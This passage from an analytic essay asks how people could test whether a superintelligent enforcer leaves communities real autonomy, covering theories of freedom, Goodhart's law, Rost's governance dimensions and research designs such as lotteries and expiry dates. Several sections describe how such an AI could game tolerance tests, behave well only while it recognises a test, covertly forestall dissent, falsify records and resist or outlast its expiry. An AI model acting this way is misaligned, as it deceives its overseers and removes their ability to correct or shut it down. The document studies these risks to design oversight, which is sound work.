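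Whether a choice is someone's own is therefore a separate question from whether they could have done otherwise. Suppose the enforcer in case 3 secretly intends to stop anyone from leaving D, but the six communities there never find out because none of them wants to leave.

| | Another permitted policy would have succeeded | Another permitted policy would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| They chose D for their own reasons | Case 3 | Case 3 with the secret plan |
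| They chose D because of the enforcer | Most of those at D in cases 2 and 4 | The same communities with the secret plan |

Substantive autonomy requires being able to form goals and carry them out, so the secret plan reduces autonomy even though nobody encounters it. The contented communities have formed their own goals, but they could not carry out different ones.

Frankfurt's case differs from Pettit's horse because Black would have stopped Jones, while a kind rider might let the horse go anywhere. In the original case 3, a community that came to want E would get it. Pettit would still call the community unfree, because it would get E only with the enforcer's permission. It seems more accurate to call its autonomy real but insecure. The community can form and carry out its own goals today, but it has no protection if the enforcer changes its mind. Republicans may reply that insecure freedom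 isn't freedom. An investigator can record both the community's present ability to act and its lack of protection without settling that dispute.

### What an investigator should measure

These theories call for different evidence.

| Theory | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Pettit, Sparrow | Whether people can check, overrule or remove the enforcer |
| Luck | The same, and whether it interferes only when that is right |
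| Carter, Kramer | How likely it is to prevent each action or combination of actions |
| Simpson | How reliably its own values restrain it |
| Kolodny | Whether people fear, flatter or defer to those who hold power, and how easily they can escape it |
| List and Valentini | What others prevent, or could prevent if their wishes changed, justified or not |
| Frankfurt | Why people made the choices they did |

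The defiance test suits Carter and Kramer's view better than Pettit's. For years, Russia tolerated Abkhazia's ban on selling homes to Russians, which is evidence that it was unlikely to stop the ban. Pettit would ask whether Abkhazians had any means of forcing Russia to tolerate it. They had some, because crowds had driven out Abkhazia's presidents, but they had no control over the salary supplements or electricity that Russia provided.

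An investigator could test for control by looking for an occasion when people overruled the enforcer on something it wanted and it obeyed. Such a case would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because the record would be the same whether the enforcer had to obey, as Pettit requires, or merely chose to.

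## Testing an enforcer more capable than its testers

If people overruled an enforcer and it obeyed, it might have staged the whole episode. Human authorities also stage shows of autonomy, but they usually fail to control everything outsiders learn. The Lytton commission, for instance, heard from people in Manchuria whom Japan had tried to keep away from it. Much of the evidence about whether autonomy is real or nominal comes from such failures, and a superintelligent enforcer might leave very few.

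### Four differences from human authorities

Researchers who study a human authority can usually find people it does not control. Difference-in-differences estimates of preclearance's effects, for example, relied on counties that had not needed federal approval. If one enforcer governed every community, there would be no such comparison group. Researchers could compare the world before and after the enforcer arrived, but they would struggle to separate its effects from other changes at the time, including whatever else superintelligence had made possible.

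A superintelligence might also foresee defiance and prevent it without any visible act. If a community was about to adopt policy E, the policy's most persuasive advocate might get an attractive job offer elsewhere, and nobody would know that the enforcer had arranged it. Human governments forestall opposition too. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad, 2016) argues that governments and dissidents each act on what they expect the other to do. When governments repress people preventively, observed dissent does not meaningfully predict how they will respond to it. But secret police miss people, and they keep files that researchers can sometimes read later.

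Human authorities also have limited attention and need things from others. Abkhazia could resist Russia partly because Russia had other concerns and did not want to look unreliable to its allies. Censorship in China takes a lot of labour. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014) puts the number of censors at about 200,000, working by hand in government and inside social media companies. *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) points out that such a large system reveals a great deal about itself and the government's intentions. A superintelligence could watch every community at once and might need nothing from any of them.

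Finally, it could work out which signs people were using to judge their autonomy, and supply them.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. This is now called *Goodhart's law*. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail when it becomes a target:

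- **Regressional:** the measure differs from the goal, so a high score partly reflects the difference.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal at ordinary values but not at extreme ones.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising one does not raise the other.
- **Adversarial:** somebody games the measure.

An enforcer could game the defiance test by permitting harmless defiance. Suppose observers score an enforcer by the share of 20 defiant acts it allows, and the enforcer cares about only five of them. If it blocks those five and allows the rest, it scores 75 per cent. Another enforcer with the same concerns might allow four of the five but only nine of the other 15. It would score 65 per cent, although it gave people far more freedom where they and the enforcer really disagreed.

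Chinese censorship produces a similar pattern. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* reports that criticism of the state and its leaders routinely appears online. Censors are much more likely to remove posts that might lead to collective action, even posts that support the government. Anyone who measured freedom by counting critical posts would overestimate it, whether or not the censors were trying to impress researchers.

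If observers gave more weight to matters the enforcer cares about, as they did with Russia and Abkhazia, a superintelligence that knew this could pretend to care about something trivial. It could object strongly, impose a penalty without losing anything itself, and then give way.

A simple model shows why a very high score might even be a bad sign. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the equation

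*M* = *G* + ξ

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the harm is slight. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge values of the goal, then *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the highest scores. An enforcer with a nearly perfect score for tolerance would then tend to allow less autonomy than one with a merely excellent score. The discrepancies in the model are random rather than deliberate, but gaming is a good reason to expect large ones.

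If the enforcer punished a community for adopting E, which its published rules allow, people would learn that those rules were incomplete. If it left the community alone but knew what observers were looking for, the result would be much weaker evidence of real autonomy.

The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret, and this worked in China. King and colleagues measured the censors' tolerance by submitting posts on randomly chosen subjects and recording which ones disappeared. PDEL's summary of the project, *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, reports that assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts. The method depends on censors treating the researchers' posts like anyone else's.

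AI models can already often recognise a test, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. An enforcer that recognised a trial of its tolerance could allow everything until the trial ended. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which the model Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one task, and in 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour.

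### Rost's six dimensions

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligence with a deliberately limited role, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking that countries keep their treaties. National and local governments keep all other powers, and human institutions may suspend or dissolve the arrangement. Rost also assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job. The table lists the six dimensions on which Rost assesses the arrangement.

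| Dimension | Question | Rost's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a right to govern that citizens could accept? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
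| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Institutional resilience | Would everything else keep working if it failed? | Structural failure that better design might repair |

A structural failure is one that persists however people build the system. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could repair subsidiarity by enforcing the limits of the superintelligence's mandate. Several superintelligences could improve resilience by checking one another.

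The subsidiarity problem shows how autonomy could become nominal without any threats. Legislatures that saw the superintelligence do its first job well might vote to give it a second, and then a third. Each transfer would be democratic, but communities could be left with very little to decide.

Legitimacy is harder to repair. On John Rawls's theory, citizens must be able to assess the reasons for using political power, which they could not do if the reasoning were beyond human understanding. On non-domination, Rost argues that existing theory does not explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of a far more capable ruler.

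Rost also argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, which are independent checks among humans, would fail together under a superintelligence because they all rely on overseers who can judge performance for themselves. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. If the legislators lost the ability to judge the bank's performance, they could not assess its explanations, recognise a bad answer or know when to dismiss anyone.

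Tests of autonomy could all fail at once, because observers often learn about options, diversity and defiance from the same archives and witnesses. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 per cent chance of missing hidden control. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they err only when the records they share have been falsified, all five will miss it in 20 per cent of cases, and adding more tests that rely on those records won't lower that figure.

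### Whether people need to match the enforcer

Rost explains this by saying that theories of government assume *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. The conclusion that checks fail under a "radical" difference in capability is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a difference radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to sustain the checks. This definition doesn't settle whether a particular superintelligence would be that far beyond people, or on which subjects.

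Rost anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the six dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that not every institution fails under the framework, but they do not show which of a superintelligence's actions people would be unable to judge.

People can often check a result without following the reasoning behind it. Few chess players understand every move a strong program makes, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. A community that adopts E can see whether it still has E a year later, though it may never find out why nobody proposed F. Rost accepts that people might judge a superintelligence by its results in some areas, but warns that the superintelligence could shape the measures they use. People therefore don't seem to need cognitive abilities comparable to the enforcer's to check whether permitted policies survive, provided they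 can observe this for themselves. Comparable abilities matter much more for detecting hidden influence.

Rost's analysis also assumes a single superintelligence. If there were several, people could reduce their own disadvantage by using one to examine another, but they would then have to find out whether the two were cooperating.

### Baselines and staggered introduction

People might adapt several research designs to test an enforcer if they started early enough. These adaptations extrapolate from research on human institutions, and nobody has tried them on anything so much more capable than its testers.

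Before the enforcer has any power, researchers could hold the ballot that would distinguish case 3 from case 4. They could also record the policies each community has and the proposals it drafts and drops. If communities later stopped drafting anything like E, F or G, these records would show the change.

The records would have to start well before the enforcer began operating, because communities that knew it was coming might adjust early, as Florida's legislature did before the Supreme Court's ruling in 2026. The enforcer might falsify the records later, so rival organisations should hold copies on paper.

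Introducing the enforcer in stages would help show whether it had caused any change. Suppose it starts work in three groups of communities in different years, and a lottery decides the order. The table shows the percentage of each group that has policy E, F or G.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer arrives in year 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enforcer arrives in year 3 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
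| Enforcer arrives in year 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Each fall coincides with the enforcer's arrival, while the groups still waiting for it continue as before. A change in fashion would probably have affected all three groups at about the same time.

By year 4 no group is still waiting, so the design can detect fear that takes hold quickly but not a change in wishes that takes a generation. An enforcer that understood the design could also tolerate everything until it had reached the last group. Some rules cannot be introduced in stages. If the enforcer prevented conquest in only a third of the world, the protected communities would differ from the rest for reasons other than fear.

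### Exemptions by lottery

In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin recommend that governments test laws by randomly assigning people or firms to different rules, as medical researchers assign patients to treatments. A lottery could likewise choose comparison communities that the enforcer would not advise. These communities would also have none of the enforcer's machines, but the ban on H would still apply, so human inspectors would have to look for H.

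If 12 per cent of the ordinary communities and 41 per cent of the exempt ones then adopted E, F or G, the enforcer's presence was probably keeping some communities from adopting them, through either fear or advice. The lottery is essential because an enforcer that picked the exempt communities could choose ones that liked D anyway.

The design fails if people do not believe the exemption is real and stay at D out of fear. Ordinary communities may also copy exempt ones, which would make the difference between them look smaller. Abramowicz has separately examined an objection of principle, that such experiments treat people unequally.

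If nobody can escape the enforcer's reach, researchers could randomise what people know about it. *Randomizing ... What?* describes an experiment of this kind during the 2008 election in the US state of Georgia. Researchers told roughly half of 20,000 recently registered mothers of young children that they had a legal right to take a child into the voting booth. Any increase in turnout was not statistically significant, but significantly more of the informed mothers voted early.

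Researchers could likewise give randomly chosen communities detailed evidence that the enforcer had left E, F and G alone elsewhere. If those communities then adopted such policies more often than the others, mistrust had probably been deterring them. This test would work even under a global enforcer, but it would not detect any fear that the evidence failed to remove.

A lottery might also expose forestalling. Suppose 70 communities agree to adopt, for one year, whichever of the seven permitted policies they draw. The enforcer would not know before the draw which communities to steer away from E. To block a policy afterwards, it would have to obstruct the communities that drew it. If those that drew E, F or G failed unusually often compared with the baseline records, observers would have reason to investigate. The test requires a draw that the enforcer cannot predict or rig, and few communities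 would agree to choose how they bring up their children by lottery.

### Published thresholds

The enforcer could also announce exactly what would make it intervene. In the earlier model, it would promise to accept every policy from 25 to 55. Any visible intervention against a policy in that range would then break that promise.

The announcement would make communities' choices more informative too. An agent that wants 80 chooses 55, so if 30 communities out of 100 choose exactly 55 and hardly any choose 54, many of the 30 probably want to go further. If communities cluster at 45 instead, they may not trust the announcement, or they may just prefer 45.

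A threshold such as "serious threats to stability" would be useless, because almost any intervention would fit it. Even with a precise threshold, testers could not detect interference that left no trace. And if Sandberg was right that nobody can identify every danger in advance, the enforcer would sometimes have to choose between keeping to its list and preventing a disaster.

### Expiry dates

Thresholds, lotteries and baselines help measure what the enforcer tolerates, and an expiry date on its authority can test whether people control it. Rost includes periodic reauthorisation by human institutions in the arrangement, and discusses the Roman dictator as a precedent for correctable power. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. But a dictator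 had only a limited advantage over other Romans and cared what they thought, which might not be true of a superintelligence.

Humans cannot enforce an expiry date that takes effect only when the enforcer agrees to leave. They would have a better chance if the enforcer's power lapsed unless they renewed it, for example because its machines needed a part that only humans could make. If the machines stopped on the expiry date, that would be good evidence of human control. People would also be able to tell if the limit had failed, because the machines would keep running, but by then it might be too late to do anything about it.

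The enforcer could get around the limit by learning to make the part, or by persuading people to renew its power every time. Votes for renewal would be hard to interpret, since voters might approve of the enforcer, fear what would happen if they refused, or no longer know how to keep the peace without it. Letting its power lapse for a while would be more informative than a vote but would leave weak communities unprotected. The safest time to try this is early, while people could still shut the enforcer down by force, but an enforcer that stood down then might refuse once it was stronger.
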